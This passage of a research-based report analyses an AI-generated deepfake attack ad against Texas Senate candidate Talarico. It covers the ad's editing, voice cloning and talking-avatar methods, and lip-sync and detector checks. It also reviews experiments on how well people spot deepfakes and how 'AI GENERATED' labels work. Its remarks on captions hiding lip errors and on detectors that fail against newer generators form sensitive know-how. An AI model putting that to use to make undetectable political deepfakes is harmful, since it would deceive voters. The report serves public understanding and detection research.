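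The Talarico ad already uses something similar to both devices, with the posts on screen and the eerie second voice. The synthetic Talarico adds the delivery, as the fake Schumer did before him, since the ad could have conveyed every quoted word without him.

Viewers attribute the synthetic Talarico's tone to Talarico himself. This makes the ad different from one in which a hostile narrator reads a quotation in a sinister tone its author never intended, because viewers attribute that tone to the narrator, and few people call it a forgery. A defender could fairly point out that both involve some performance, as all quotation in advertising does.

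Some evidence suggests that the medium matters. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 participants in which fake material implicated an innocent politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. Fake videos substantially damaged the politician's reputation, but text-only fakes did not. The damage appeared in participants' attitudes, emotions and voting intentions. Videos made with AI and videos made with simpler editing did similar damage, which fits the finding of *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) that deepfakes may not be uniquely deceptive. Comparing video with text is therefore probably more relevant to the Talarico ad than comparing AI with older techniques.

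Dan's scandals were false, but Talarico's posts were real, so showing them as video could do less damage. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* also cites a 2021 study by Wittenberg and colleagues, which found that people were more inclined to believe something happened when they saw it on video than when they read about it, but were hardly more persuaded by it. If the same holds here, the ad would mainly have made viewers surer that Talarico had said these things. He had written them, so the false belief would be that he had recently read them aloud and enjoyed it.

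*Human detection* offers the committee a little support. In its experiments, 2,215 participants were better at telling real political speeches from fabricated ones when they could see and hear them than when they had only a transcript. Viewers of the Talarico ad can likewise judge his face and voice. But people also commonly catch fakes by asking whether the politician would ever say such a thing, and that question is little help with most of this ad because Talarico had already said it.

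### Mockery or unease

Flugrath thinks the edits affect viewers without their quite noticing. In his reading, the committee had no interest in debating Talarico's ideas and wanted to make him seem subtly "off." Talarico comes across as a normal, grounded teacher, Flugrath argues, and the ad adds just enough strangeness in picture and sound to make his words seem "not normal." He thinks the echoes of "white men" and "pronouns" mark Talarico as culturally suspect.

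Flugrath cites Drew Westen's 2007 book *The Political Brain* in support. Westen holds that voters respond to emotional tone, music and voice well before they weigh an argument. His examples include the 1988 ad about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who committed rape while on furlough, and a 2000 Republican ad that flashed the word "RATS" across the screen.

The comparison with "RATS" seems weak, because that word went by too fast for most viewers to notice, while the edits to the Talarico ad, such as the scream, are conspicuous. One can just as well read them as signs of a joke. An announcer introduces a dramatic reading, a spooky voice pronounces a hashtag, the fake Talarico praises his own preaching, and a meme sound follows. Political strategists told Reuters that AI video can be a tool for satire, and this ad has many of satire's usual features.

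Both readings can be partly true, because ridicule is a common way to make someone seem strange. They differ on whether viewers understand what they are watching. Viewers could easily miss the joke cues, most of which are sounds. A person scrolling with the volume off would see a smiling candidate, a flag and some real posts. The scream comes near the end and means something specific only to people who know the meme.

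A viewer who hears the "FAHH" scream can tell that somebody edited the clip to make fun of Talarico, but not that the clip itself is fake. TikTok users put the sound over real football footage, and a hostile editor could just as easily add it, along with an echo, to a real video of him.

Later ads from Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, made the joke visible on screen. Tuquero describes one in which a fake Talarico, dressed like Julie Andrews in *The Sound of Music*, sings a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. Few viewers could mistake it for campaign footage, but Tuquero found that it still misled them about Talarico's positions. In the lyrics, he supports changing children's gender, while the real Talarico had said that month that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors.

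In its press release and its comments to CNN and Reuters, the NRSC maintained that the words in the ad were Talarico's own. It could have called the ad satire instead, as Paxton's campaign did with the dancing Cornyn. That would have been its best explanation of the invented remarks, since audiences expect a parody to make up what its target says. But calling the ad satire would have been hard to reconcile with the claim that the words were Talarico's.

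*Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*, a statement from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, went further than Flugrath, saying the video "appears intentionally designed to deceive voters." The joke cues count against this, since a committee that cared only about passing off the footage as real would hardly have opened with an announcer and closed with a scream. It seems more likely that the NRSC wanted a mocking video and didn't much mind if some people believed the footage.

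The ad may hurt Talarico even among viewers who get the joke. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a 2021 experiment by Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some of the Americans saw an altered video in which Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic congresswoman, seemed to sympathize with the Capitol rioters. The fake videos hurt the politicians' reputations even among viewers who realized they were fake. The videos weren't presented as comedy, so the result doesn't settle how people respond to parody, but it does weaken the idea that an invented remark is harmless if viewers know it is fake.

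### Experiments on sound in political ads

Flugrath's theory assumes that sound and tone can move voters, and researchers have tested this several times. *Striking a Responsive Chord* (Brader 2005) found the largest effects. Brader recruited 286 adults in Massachusetts during the 1998 Democratic primary for governor and showed them part of a local news program with a campaign ad inserted. The participants thought the study was about television news.

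In one of Brader's two experiments, 118 people heard negative scripts about issues such as crime, drugs and schools. Some saw bland shots of towns and government buildings, without music. For the others, Brader added tense, discordant music and grainy black-and-white images of violence and drug use. The share of viewers who started out undecided or on the other side and came to support the ad's sponsor was 26 percentage points higher with the threatening version. In the other experiment, uplifting music and pictures of children made people more likely to say they would vote but did not win converts.

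This is a striking result for a single ad, but it applies poorly to Texas. Brader's viewers were choosing between two Democrats in a race where only 30 percent could name their candidate beforehand, and he measured their reactions shortly after they watched. He also changed the music and the pictures together, so the music may have had very little effect.

Studies that changed only the music have generally found smaller effects. In *Does music affect citizens' evaluations of candidates?*, Heisbourg and Feitosa (2021) showed 362 people five campaign ads with either the original music or none. Music had marginal effects on how viewers rated each candidate's competence, honesty and strength as a leader, and no significant effect on how they rated compassion. In *Striking a Chord with Voters*, an Emory University honors thesis, Alpert-Wisnia (2026) tested generic and popular music in February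 2026 and found no significant effect on viewers' feelings, their opinions of the candidates or what they remembered.

Two studies of news and social media videos suggest a more limited influence. *Subordinate Frames* (Clark, 2023) reports three experiments with 847 participants, in which sad or scary music and colored graphics changed how people felt about a report on homelessness and slightly shifted their support for housing policies. *Soundtracking Policy* (Clark, 2026), a working paper, tested background music in social media videos about homelessness and immigration arrests. Viewers found the videos with music more credible and more worth sharing, but their policy views didn't change. An ad released on social media could benefit from that willingness to share even if its sound persuaded nobody directly.

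A scream or a whispered "white men" is more like somebody else's reaction to the speaker than like background music, so *Laughter and effective presidential leadership* is a closer comparison. In that study, researchers removed at most 5¾ seconds of audience laughter from a video of Ronald Reagan that ran more than five minutes, and this had a small-to-moderate effect on how viewers perceived him. The sounds in the Talarico ad are about as brief. But Reagan's audience was responding to his humor, and none of these experiments tested a sound that an opponent had added to ridicule the speaker.

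## The fake face and voice

The NRSC has disclosed very little about how it made the ad. In its press release, it described the video as "created in part using artificial intelligence software." NPR reported that it had used almost the same phrase for the Schumer ad. The phrase could mean that AI generated the synthetic Talarico's entire image and voice, while people recorded the narrator and added the text. It could also mean that AI changed only the mouth and voice in real footage of him.

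News coverage hasn't established how the fake face and voice were made. Neither the Washington Examiner nor the March reports by Dale and Reuters named any software, vendor or cost. *Secret weapon or 'slopaganda'?* (Shuham, 2026), a Washington Post article that discussed the ad more than six months later, didn't either. Dale wrote of a "fabricated" candidate and Reuters of a "computer-altered" one. Taken literally, the words describe different methods, but the reporters were probably not trying to distinguish them.

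The sources discuss cost only in general terms. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republicans find AI ads cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials. After the Schumer ad, the NRSC boasted of saving time and money, according to The Bulwark. Speed may have mattered more than money to a national committee. The Talarico ad came out eight days after he won the primary, which would have been a tight but possible schedule for an actor and a film crew.

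Campaign finance filings could eventually identify a supplier, but if the NRSC hired an outside firm, its filings might name the firm without naming the software the firm used. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) summarizes a Washington Post analysis of such filings, which found that about 30 political action committees and parties had reported paying OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The largest total, roughly $9,700, came from the Republican National Committee, which is separate from the NRSC. Consultants told the Post that the filings understate how many candidates use AI tools.

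The committee had many tools available. NOTUS noted in autumn 2025 that Google had released Veo 3 and OpenAI had released Sora 2, which both generate video from a written description. Some generators leave an invisible watermark in their output, which can later be used to identify it as generated. Governor Abbott posted a picture of a female version of Talarico in June, and Tuquero reports that Google's Gemini identified most or all of it as edited or generated. Nobody seems to have published a similar check of the NRSC's ad.

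### How software makes a talking figure

The usual process has four stages, and for this ad most of them are inferences from the finished video.

| Stage | Usual method in 2025 and 2026 | In the Talarico ad |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | A picture or footage of the person, and recordings of the voice | Inferred; nobody has publicly identified the material |
| Voice | Software reads a script in the person's voice | Inferred from the sound |
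| Face | A model generates face and mouth movement to match the audio | The NRSC confirms using AI to "visualize" him; the type of model is unknown |
| Editing | An editor cuts the clips together and adds text and sound | Evident from the text on screen, the echo voice and the reported scream |

Voice cloning means generating new speech in a particular person's voice from recordings of that person. Some systems need extra training on the person's recordings, while others can work from a single sample, an approach called zero-shot text-to-speech. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) describes the two standard tests of a cloned voice. In one, software turns the original voice and the clone into lists of numbers that describe the speaker, and researchers measure how close the lists are. In the other, they run the clone through speech recognition and count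 the words that come out wrong.

A clone can do well on both tests and still not talk like the person. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS* that a short sample conveys the timbre of a voice but gives limited evidence of its rhythm and intonation. They built a test with 37 speakers and almost 64 hours of sample recordings, and they built a system that condenses a long recording into a description of how someone speaks. The imitation improved in several respects with longer samples, up to about ten minutes, and then leveled off.

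By that measure, the podcast interviews and speeches that made Talarico well known contain far more speech than anyone would need to clone his voice. The surplus lets the cloner choose a recording that fits the script. A clean recording of him chatting happily with a podcast host would suit this one better than a recording of him arguing about a bill in a noisy chamber.

Faking the face can take even less material. *JoyStreamer-Flash* (2025) describes a kind of diffusion model that needs only a speech recording and one reference image. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture emerges. The audio guides every step, so the lips, expression and head movements develop together to fit the words. Campaign photographs are close to ideal for this because they tend to be sharp, well lit and taken from the front. The blazer, open collar and Texas flag could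 all have come from one such photograph, or equally from a written description.

Another method keeps real footage and regenerates only the mouth, which would fit Reuters' word "altered." The eyes, hair and gestures are real, but the gestures belong to some other speech. An editor who wanted Talarico to look touched just before a post about God would have to find a clip in which he already looked that way.

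The voice and the picture needn't come from separate programs either, because some models now produce video and sound together. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) shows that such a model can speak in a chosen voice after researchers add one small component, train it a little further and give it a short recording of the speaker. On 674 pairs of speakers and texts, the modified model matched the original voices more closely than five dedicated voice-cloning systems. The paper appeared in August 2026, five months after the ad, so it doesn't show what the committee could have bought in March.

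Generating this kind of footage takes little computing. *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) reports that three freely available models took between 3 and 33 minutes to generate each five-second clip of a person speaking on a single high-end chip. Fourteen such clips would roughly cover the synthetic Talarico's time on screen, so one chip could generate a single version in under eight hours. This estimate excludes sound, editing and failed attempts, and it doesn't show what the NRSC paid.

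### Why long speech used to be hard

Until recently, a performance as long as the fake Talarico's was hard to produce. Video models typically generate a long video as a series of short clips, and small errors in one clip carry over into the next. *StableAvatar* (2025) traces part of the problem to the audio. The underlying video models were not built to process sound, so feeding speech into them introduced errors that built up from clip to clip. According to *Live Avatar* (2025), videos made with existing methods stopped resembling the person and became discolored within minutes.

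Both works offer remedies. StableAvatar adjusts its output as it goes, using its own developing prediction of how sound and picture fit together. Live Avatar keeps one frame of the person as a permanent reference. It also stores its memory of earlier frames in a deliberately noisy form, which obscures small flaws but preserves the motion. Live Avatar, published in December 2025, three months before the ad, reported generating video of unlimited length in real time.

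Cloned voices can drift too. *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech* (2026) tested this by having a model generate the last minute of call-center conversations, about the length of the fake Talarico's monologue. An average similarity score over the whole minute could hide a short lapse, so the paper also scored the speech in short windows. The researchers listened to the worst-scoring windows and heard severe distortions and places where the voice had switched to a different speaker.

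The NRSC may not have needed to generate the fake speech in one take. The script consists of five separate passages with short remarks around them. The longest, which begins "There but for the grace of God go I," has 48 words and would take about 20 seconds to read aloud. An editor could have generated each passage separately, discarded the bad attempts, and joined the good ones where a caption or an echo would hide the cut. So the ad shows that someone could produce more than a minute of consistent fake speech, but not that a model produced it all at once. Keeping the face, light and voice consistent between passages would still have taken a good model or many attempts.

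### Farid's assessment

Hany Farid, the Berkeley specialist who had criticized the Schumer ad, told Dale in an email that the fake face and voice were "very good" and the overall result "hyper-realistic," apart from "a slight misalignment between audio and video." He did not think most people would immediately know that it was fake.

Farid didn't say how he found the misalignment, and he may have just noticed it while watching. The best-known systematic method compares phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, with visemes, the mouth shapes that go with them. *PIA* (2025) lists the sounds that lip-sync fakes most often get wrong. A speaker has to close the lips to say *p*, *b* or *m*, and bring the lower lip to the teeth for *f* or *v*. If the soundtrack has a clear *b* while the lips stay apart, the sound and the mouth don't match. Farid helped develop this method as a coauthor of a 2020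 paper on such mismatches, which *DeepFake Doctor* (2025) cites.

The last post in the ad, about the 2004 march, would be a good test of the lip sync. Speakers close their lips to say *p*, *b* and *m*, and nine of the post's twenty words contain at least one of these letters, including "brings," "back," "memories" and "being" near the start. An analyst could go through the sentence frame by frame and check whether the lips close at least nine times, at the right moments.

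Software can do a version of the same job. *Lip-Focused Audio-Visual Consistency Detects Speech Content Manipulation beyond Coarse Synchronization* (2026) surveys several methods:

- One measures whether speech and mouth movement line up in time.
- Another generates the lip movements that the soundtrack ought to produce and compares them with the ones in the video.
- A third makes two transcripts, one from the sound and one from lip-reading, and looks for disagreements.

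Timing checks miss more fakes when the forger has used a tool that repairs the lip sync, which is increasingly common. *LoCC* (2026) therefore looks for subtler flaws, using a model trained to reconstruct real mouths frame by frame. The reconstruction closely matches the original when the video is real, but small inconsistencies appear over time when the lip sync is faked.

A slight misalignment between sound and picture is weak evidence of a fake on its own, because editing, compression or a slow connection can put the two a fraction of a second out of step in a real video. A constant delay suggests a technical fault, while wrong mouth shapes for particular sounds point more strongly to a fake. It's unclear from Farid's brief description which he saw. He already knew the ad was a deepfake, so he didn't need the misalignment to prove it.

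### The covered mouth

All these checks require a view of the mouth, which the ad often doesn't show. Flugrath argued in The Bulwark that the posts over the synthetic Talarico's mouth make him "harder to read." The posts also hide the area where this kind of fake is most likely to contain errors.

The caption over the lower face removes one of a viewer's better clues. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) asked people who had just judged real and fake videos which cues they had used. Those who relied on visual appearance, such as irregularities in the face, correctly identified about 84 percent of the deepfakes, compared with about 69 percent for those who relied on the voice and about 48 percent for those who relied on production quality. People chose their own cues and often used several at once, so the figures don't prove that looking at the face caused the better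 results, but they suggest that covering the lower face makes a deepfake harder to spot and that the voice is a poor substitute.

The mouth may be easier to see during the invented remarks, since the ad has no post to display. If so, viewers would have the best chance of spotting the fake by eye in these remarks, for example in "best for last," which has a *b* and an *f* in quick succession. But each remark lasts only a couple of seconds.

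The effect on detection software is less predictable. A program that compares lips with sound cannot work while the lips are hidden. Programs that examine the whole face can still use the eyes and skin, but some rely heavily on the mouth, which their makers did not intend. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (Cascone, Cascone and colleagues, 2026) tested a leading detector, DFD-FCG, on a real video of a person who sometimes spoke and sometimes listened. The detector wrongly flagged the person as fake mostly during the silences, when the mouth barely moved. A caption over a moving mouth might have a similar effect and make the synthetic Talarico look more suspicious to DFD-FCG. Nobody has tested this on the ad, and a detector that reacts to stillness would be just as likely to flag a real politician whose mouth was behind a caption.

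The pandemic prompted earlier research on detecting deepfakes when the mouth is hidden. In *Deepfake Detection for Facial Images with Facemasks*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2022) noted that nobody had yet assessed detectors on fake faces wearing masks. They tried two ways of preparing detectors for such faces, and cropping the face worked better than using a patch. That suggests developers can adapt detectors to a covered mouth, at least when the covering is a mask that stays in place, though captions that come and go are a somewhat different problem.

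The NRSC has not commented on the placement of the posts, and it is unknown whether it covered the mouth on purpose. There is an innocent explanation, since many people watch online videos with the sound off and an ad built around quotations has to show them somewhere. But an editor could have put the posts beside or below the face, and one who disliked how the lips looked in a shot could have used the text to hide them.

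### How well people tell such videos from real ones

Some political operatives told Axios that most voters can now tell what's real and what isn't. Recent experiments give that only limited support.

Chen and Goh showed 195 adults aged 21 to 40 short clips, with sound, of public figures speaking. Each participant judged two real and two fake clips from a set of 20 that the researchers had collected from YouTube and similar sources. Participants correctly identified 72 percent of the deepfakes and 79 percent of the real videos. They were equally confident about both, averaging about 3.6 on a five-point scale. So when a fake fooled them, they tended not to feel the doubt that might have made them check.

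A much smaller experiment, reported in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), had a similar result. Its 24 participants judged whether the speaker in each clip was really the person named, and they correctly identified 73 percent of the fakes. Only 37.5 percent of them believed they could detect deepfakes in daily life.

People were far worse at spotting fakes from the newest generators. Shykula and colleagues recruited an estimated 118 student volunteers, mostly from technical universities. In each session, a volunteer judged 30 silent five-second clips of people speaking and could replay each one up to ten times. Some fakes came from two existing collections and others from seven recent video generators. The volunteers caught 74.5 and 69.8 percent of the fakes in the two collections, close to Chen and Goh's figure, but only 52.6 percent of those from the recent generators. They recognized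 about three-quarters of the real clips throughout.

The results varied enormously with the software:

| Generator | Share of its fakes that volunteers caught |
|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | 76.5% |
| Wan 2.6 | 75.2% |
| Kling 3.0 | 58.5% |
| Veo 3.1 | 47.5% |
| LTX 2.3, starting from a real image | 25.2% |

Volunteers also called 24 percent of the *real* clips fake, the same as the last figure in the table, so in effect they couldn't tell these LTX videos from genuine footage. Starting from a real image seems to help the forger, and a committee with a candidate's photographs could easily have done so. Nobody outside the NRSC and its suppliers knows which software made the Talarico ad, so outsiders can't say which row of the table is closest to it.

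The researchers made their commercial clips in March 2026, the same month as the ad, but the viewing conditions differ. Someone who watches the whole ad has 85 seconds to become suspicious instead of five, and can hear whether the voice matches the lips. Some Texans also know Talarico's face and manner, while the volunteers were mostly watching strangers. But the volunteers knew they were looking for fakes and could replay a clip ten times. Someone scrolling past a political video has only the narrator's introduction and the label as a warning. The study also excluded clips with text on them or a badly obstructed view, so it doesn't measure the effect of a covered mouth.

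Detection software wouldn't necessarily have done better. The same study tested nine detectors, all trained on a 2019 collection of face swaps and similar manipulations. Each detector's score is the percentage of the time it ranks a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video, so 50 is no better than chance. DFD-FCG, the detector that had trouble with still mouths, scored 94.3 on one of the existing collections but 49.8 on the new clips. The highest score on the new clips was 69.7.

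Much of the trouble seems to come from out-of-date training. Retraining the best detector on clips from a single recent generator raised its scores for Grok Imagine, Veo and Wan 2.6 above 93. But its score for Kling barely moved, and retraining it on a different generator's clips brought almost no overall gain or even made it worse. Software and people also fail on different videos. The LTX clips that volunteers could not distinguish from real footage were among the easier ones for several detectors, three of which scored about 80 or higher on them without retraining.

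## The "AI GENERATED" label and how viewers respond to such labels

The NRSC labeled the ad "AI GENERATED" at the bottom right of the picture. According to Dale's timing for CNN, the label first appears soon after the ad begins, in small text above the committee's logo, and stays for about three seconds. While the synthetic Talarico speaks, a fainter and even smaller version replaces it for more than a minute. The slightly larger, darker version returns for the last five seconds.

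The label is on screen for almost the whole ad, but the clearer version appears for only about eight of the 85 seconds, probably during the narrator's opening and closing lines, when viewers need it least. The label is least clear while the deepfake of Talarico is talking. Nobody in the NRSC transcript mentions AI, so people who listen without watching, including blind people, are not told that the ad uses it.

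A label shown throughout an ad can reach people who see only part of it. Paxton's ad with the dancing Cornyn carried its notice only at the end, so anyone who stopped watching early missed it. A clip cut from the middle of the NRSC's ad would still include the "AI GENERATED" label, though only in its faint version.

### Opinions of the label

Farid told Dale that the label didn't come close to appropriate disclosure, because the average person "doom scrolling" would not notice it. Although he is a specialist, he hadn't noticed it himself when he first looked at the video. Reuters called the font "easy-to-miss." Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, told Common Dreams that the label was "all but invisible" and more like an admission of wrongdoing than an effort at transparency.

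Weissman's first point is stronger than his second. A committee that only wanted to hide its use of AI would probably not have announced it in a press release, which also says that the video "includes an AI disclaimer." The video does include one, but a disclaimer can be hard to read, and few people who came across the ad in a feed would have read the release.

Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, took a milder view. She told Dale that campaigns seemed to be treating synthetic media less as "something covert" and more as something they could use openly if they told viewers. She thought secrecy might have backfired by looking dishonest. Dale gives two examples of the older, covert approach. In 2023, Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign mixed fake images of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci with real ones. In 2024, a consultant working for Dean Phillips's campaign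 hired someone to imitate Joe Biden's voice in a robocall that urged New Hampshire voters to skip the primary.

Political consultants seem to accept the norm that Kreps described, at least in principle. In a survey reported in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 68 percent of Republican consultants said it would be ethical to make an AI-generated ad with disclosure, but only 20 percent said it would be ethical to make a whole ad with AI without disclosing it. Among Democratic consultants, the figures were 56 and 11 percent.

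Franz and Ridout (2026) report in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* that many of the ads do not disclose their use of AI. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) also found non-disclosure, along with rising use of AI. The NRSC was more open than many advertisers because it labeled its ad, though this is a low standard.

### Do viewers notice a label?

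No published experiment appears to have tested a faint corner label on a political video. The closest evidence, from still images, suggests that even a legible label can have little effect on what people think they saw.

Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real photograph or a nearly identical AI-generated image. Some people saw the AI image with a caption that called it AI-generated and named the software. Afterward, the researchers asked everyone whether the image was AI-generated:

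| What participants saw | Share who said it was AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% |
| Real photograph, with the agency's credit | 42.9% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% |
| AI image, labeled | 51.6% |

The label raised the share of correct answers by only about six percentage points, and almost half of the people shown it still answered incorrectly. Participants spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, so they weren't rushing. But they were asked the question after reading the article and deciding whether to sign up for a newsletter, so some may have seen the caption and forgotten it.

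Laboratory evidence on attention is more encouraging. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 30 people looking at real and AI-generated faces, some of which were labeled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human." Participants took more and shorter glances at the labeled faces, and their brains responded to the presence of a label within about a third of a second. But the faces in the study were still, whereas the synthetic Talarico moves and talks, and the posts on screen give viewers something to read besides the label.

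Nearly everyone remembers a label that is hard to miss. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 97.8 percent of people who saw an AI label while using a chatbot correctly recalled it later. Label design probably explains much of the difference between that result and Farid's experience.

In interviews for *Signals of Provenance* (2025), sighted people liked single-line AI labels because they were easy to understand. Some were confused by an Instagram label that rotated with other information, and one said it should stay still. The NRSC's label is simple and stays in one corner, so its main weaknesses are its size and faintness.

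Rafferty (2026), in *43% of voters say they've been fooled by AI ads this campaign*, reports a Scripps News/Talker Research poll from October. The 43% figure suggests the problem is common, but people can only report being fooled if they later found out, or think they did, so polling can't fill the gap in the evidence.

### Do they then believe that the video is fake?

Viewers who read the label may not believe it, or may not understand what it applies to. The best evidence comes from *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026), which reports three experiments with a total of 673 people in the United States and Britain.

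The first two experiments used a 60-second video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The researchers made the deepfake by swapping one actor's face for another's. The third experiment used a two-minute AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing that someone had seen her eating meat. Before watching, some participants read a warning that the video had "been identified and flagged as a deepfake video," along with a short definition of the term.

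Among people who saw a fake video after this specific warning, 69 percent in the first experiment, 82 percent in the second and 60 percent in the third believed it was a deepfake. Between about a fifth and two-fifths did not accept the warning, even though it was far more prominent than the NRSC's label.

Those who did believe it mostly cited something in the video, such as visual defects, and fewer than half mentioned the warning. They seem to have treated the warning as a reason to look for flaws. The Talarico ad has few obvious flaws and often covers the mouth with text, so someone who notices the faint label and then checks the face may become less sure that the label is right.

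The second experiment also tested a general warning that deepfakes exist, which had no measurable effect on whether people thought the video was fake. The NRSC's label is more specific because it is in the ad itself, but it doesn't identify which part of the ad is AI-generated.

A label's wording affects what viewers infer. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) summarizes earlier research in which people correctly connected "AI Generated" with AI-made content but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Scott Brennen of New York University said that people who saw Michigan's required wording, which used the word "manipulated," generally guessed that someone had edited the video and didn't think of AI.

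*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) distinguishes labels that describe how content was made from labels that warn that it may mislead. In the research it reviews, both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but the warnings were better at discouraging people from sharing them. The NRSC's label is of the first, milder kind. It identifies the technology well but doesn't warn viewers that the ad might mislead them.

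### Does knowing stop the influence?

Clark and Lewandowsky also asked participants whether the person in the video was guilty. In principle, a fabricated confession is no evidence of guilt, so anyone who knew that the video was fake should have answered "impossible to say." Many didn't. The table gives the share of people who judged the person guilty and explained this by pointing to the deepfake's content:

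| Experiment | No warning | Specific warning | Warned, and believed the video was fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bribe | Not tested | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| 2: bribe | 86.5% | 47.1% | 44.7% (includes people who saw the general warning) |
| 3: eating meat | 87.5% | 56.0% | 50.0% |

In the first two experiments, a comparison group watched a version of the video in which background noise hid the confession. Only 12 percent of that group in the first experiment and 10 percent in the second judged Carter guilty based on the video. In the first experiment, guilt ratings on a scale from −3 to +3 averaged 0.87 among people who saw the flagged deepfake and −0.40 in the comparison group. The difference was nearly one standard deviation, which is large for this kind of study. People who saw the flagged deepfake also rated Carter less suitable for public office.

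But in the second experiment, the specific warning removed more than 60 percent of the deepfake's effect on the guilt rating, cutting the increase over the comparison group from 2.43 points to 0.91.

There are reasons for caution about the rest. Carter is a fictional character in a fictional deepfake, so some participants may have treated the confession as part of a story, as they would in a film. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out, though they found no sign of it in participants' written explanations. Some groups were also small, and only 34 people saw the flagged deepfake in the second experiment.

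A larger study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), had a similar result. It included two experiments, each with 1,250 British adults. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake in which a witness accused a fictional local politician of being the driver. Some first saw a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was "likely to be false."

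The warning changed what people thought of the video more than what they thought of the politician. In the first experiment, it accounted for about 27 percent of the variation in how fake the video seemed and about 13 percent of the variation in how guilty the politician seemed. The figures in the second experiment were 18 and 6 percent. In both experiments, participants who saw the warning still thought the politician was guiltier than people who had seen no video did.

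Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike having a gap in a story. If they discard the accusation, they don't know who was driving, so they keep using the only answer they have. This explanation fits the Talarico ad less well, because voters have no such gap to fill and can find plenty of real footage of him talking about his beliefs. Viewers may find it easier to discard a fake manner of speaking when they know the real one, although many Texans wouldn't have known Talarico well in March.

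Both studies also made their warnings much easier to notice than the NRSC's label. Spearing and colleagues showed the warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds before the video. They note that real-world warnings are often subtle and may go unnoticed, so their results could overstate how well warnings work.

#### Schiff's remark to Reuters

Reuters reported in March that, according to Daniel Schiff of Purdue University, research suggests disclaimers do not prevent false ads from persuading voters. The article did not name the research, but Schiff may well have meant Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, since they had appeared less than three months earlier. The experiments support his remark if "prevent" means "stop completely," but a reader could easily take it to mean that disclaimers do nothing, which the experiments contradict.

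He may also have been thinking of research on written messages, where labels have had even less effect. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-generated argument about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some people that an AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Nearly 95 percent of the people who saw a label believed it. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect.

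This result is less worrying than it sounds. An argument about student-athletes can be good no matter who wrote it, so readers who learned that it came from AI had no strong reason to ignore it. A confession, however, is useful as evidence only if the person made it. The Talarico ad has both kinds of content. A viewer who learns that AI generated the footage still has reason to consider the posts, but no reason to believe that Talarico praised them.

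*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found in an experiment that labeling a chatbot as AI didn't reduce persuasion either, even though nearly everyone remembered the label, but telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them did. The NRSC's logo, which sits directly below the label in the Talarico ad, is a little like that second notice. Viewers who recognize the logo know that an opponent made the ad, which may put them on guard more than the words "AI GENERATED" do.

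#### Fuller explanations

Longer corrections seem to work better than bare labels. Dan's experiment found that fake scandal videos damaged politicians' reputations and that journalistic fact checks reduced the harm. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested homemade deepfakes about invented political scandals on 443 people. The videos planted false memories and in some cases reduced reported voting intention by up to 20 percent. A follow-up with 300 people found no lasting effect on beliefs or memories after the researchers had explained the deception.

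PsyPost reports, however, that fact checks in the study by Hameleers and colleagues did not fully repair the damage. Still, a fact check can explain what is false and what is true, which a two-word label can't do.

### Labels on political ads

Unlike most of these experiments, a 2024 study by researchers at New York University's Center on Technology Policy used ads. According to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*, the researchers showed more than 1,000 people ads by fictional candidates, some with AI disclaimers, and asked how trustworthy the candidates seemed and how truthful the ads were. The disclaimers largely hurt the candidates who used them, even when the use of AI was harmless.

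Brennen, who worked on the study, told Marketplace that people who saw an attack ad without a label rated the attacker and the target about equally. A label lowered their opinion of the attacker but did not change their opinion of the target.

In the Talarico race, the label may not even have hurt the attacker, because the NRSC is a party committee that doesn't appear on the ballot, and Republicans had no nominee in March for voters to punish. Voters who disliked the use of AI might have blamed Republicans in general, but the experiment didn't test that. If the experiment's other result applies here, the label would have done little to help Talarico.

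The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos and found that voters became significantly more distrustful of the videos that carried one, FiftyPlusOne reports. Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* notes that this happened even when the ad contained no AI-generated content. Consultants have an interest in showing that disclaimers do harm, so the study deserves some caution, but its result is consistent with New York University's narrower finding.

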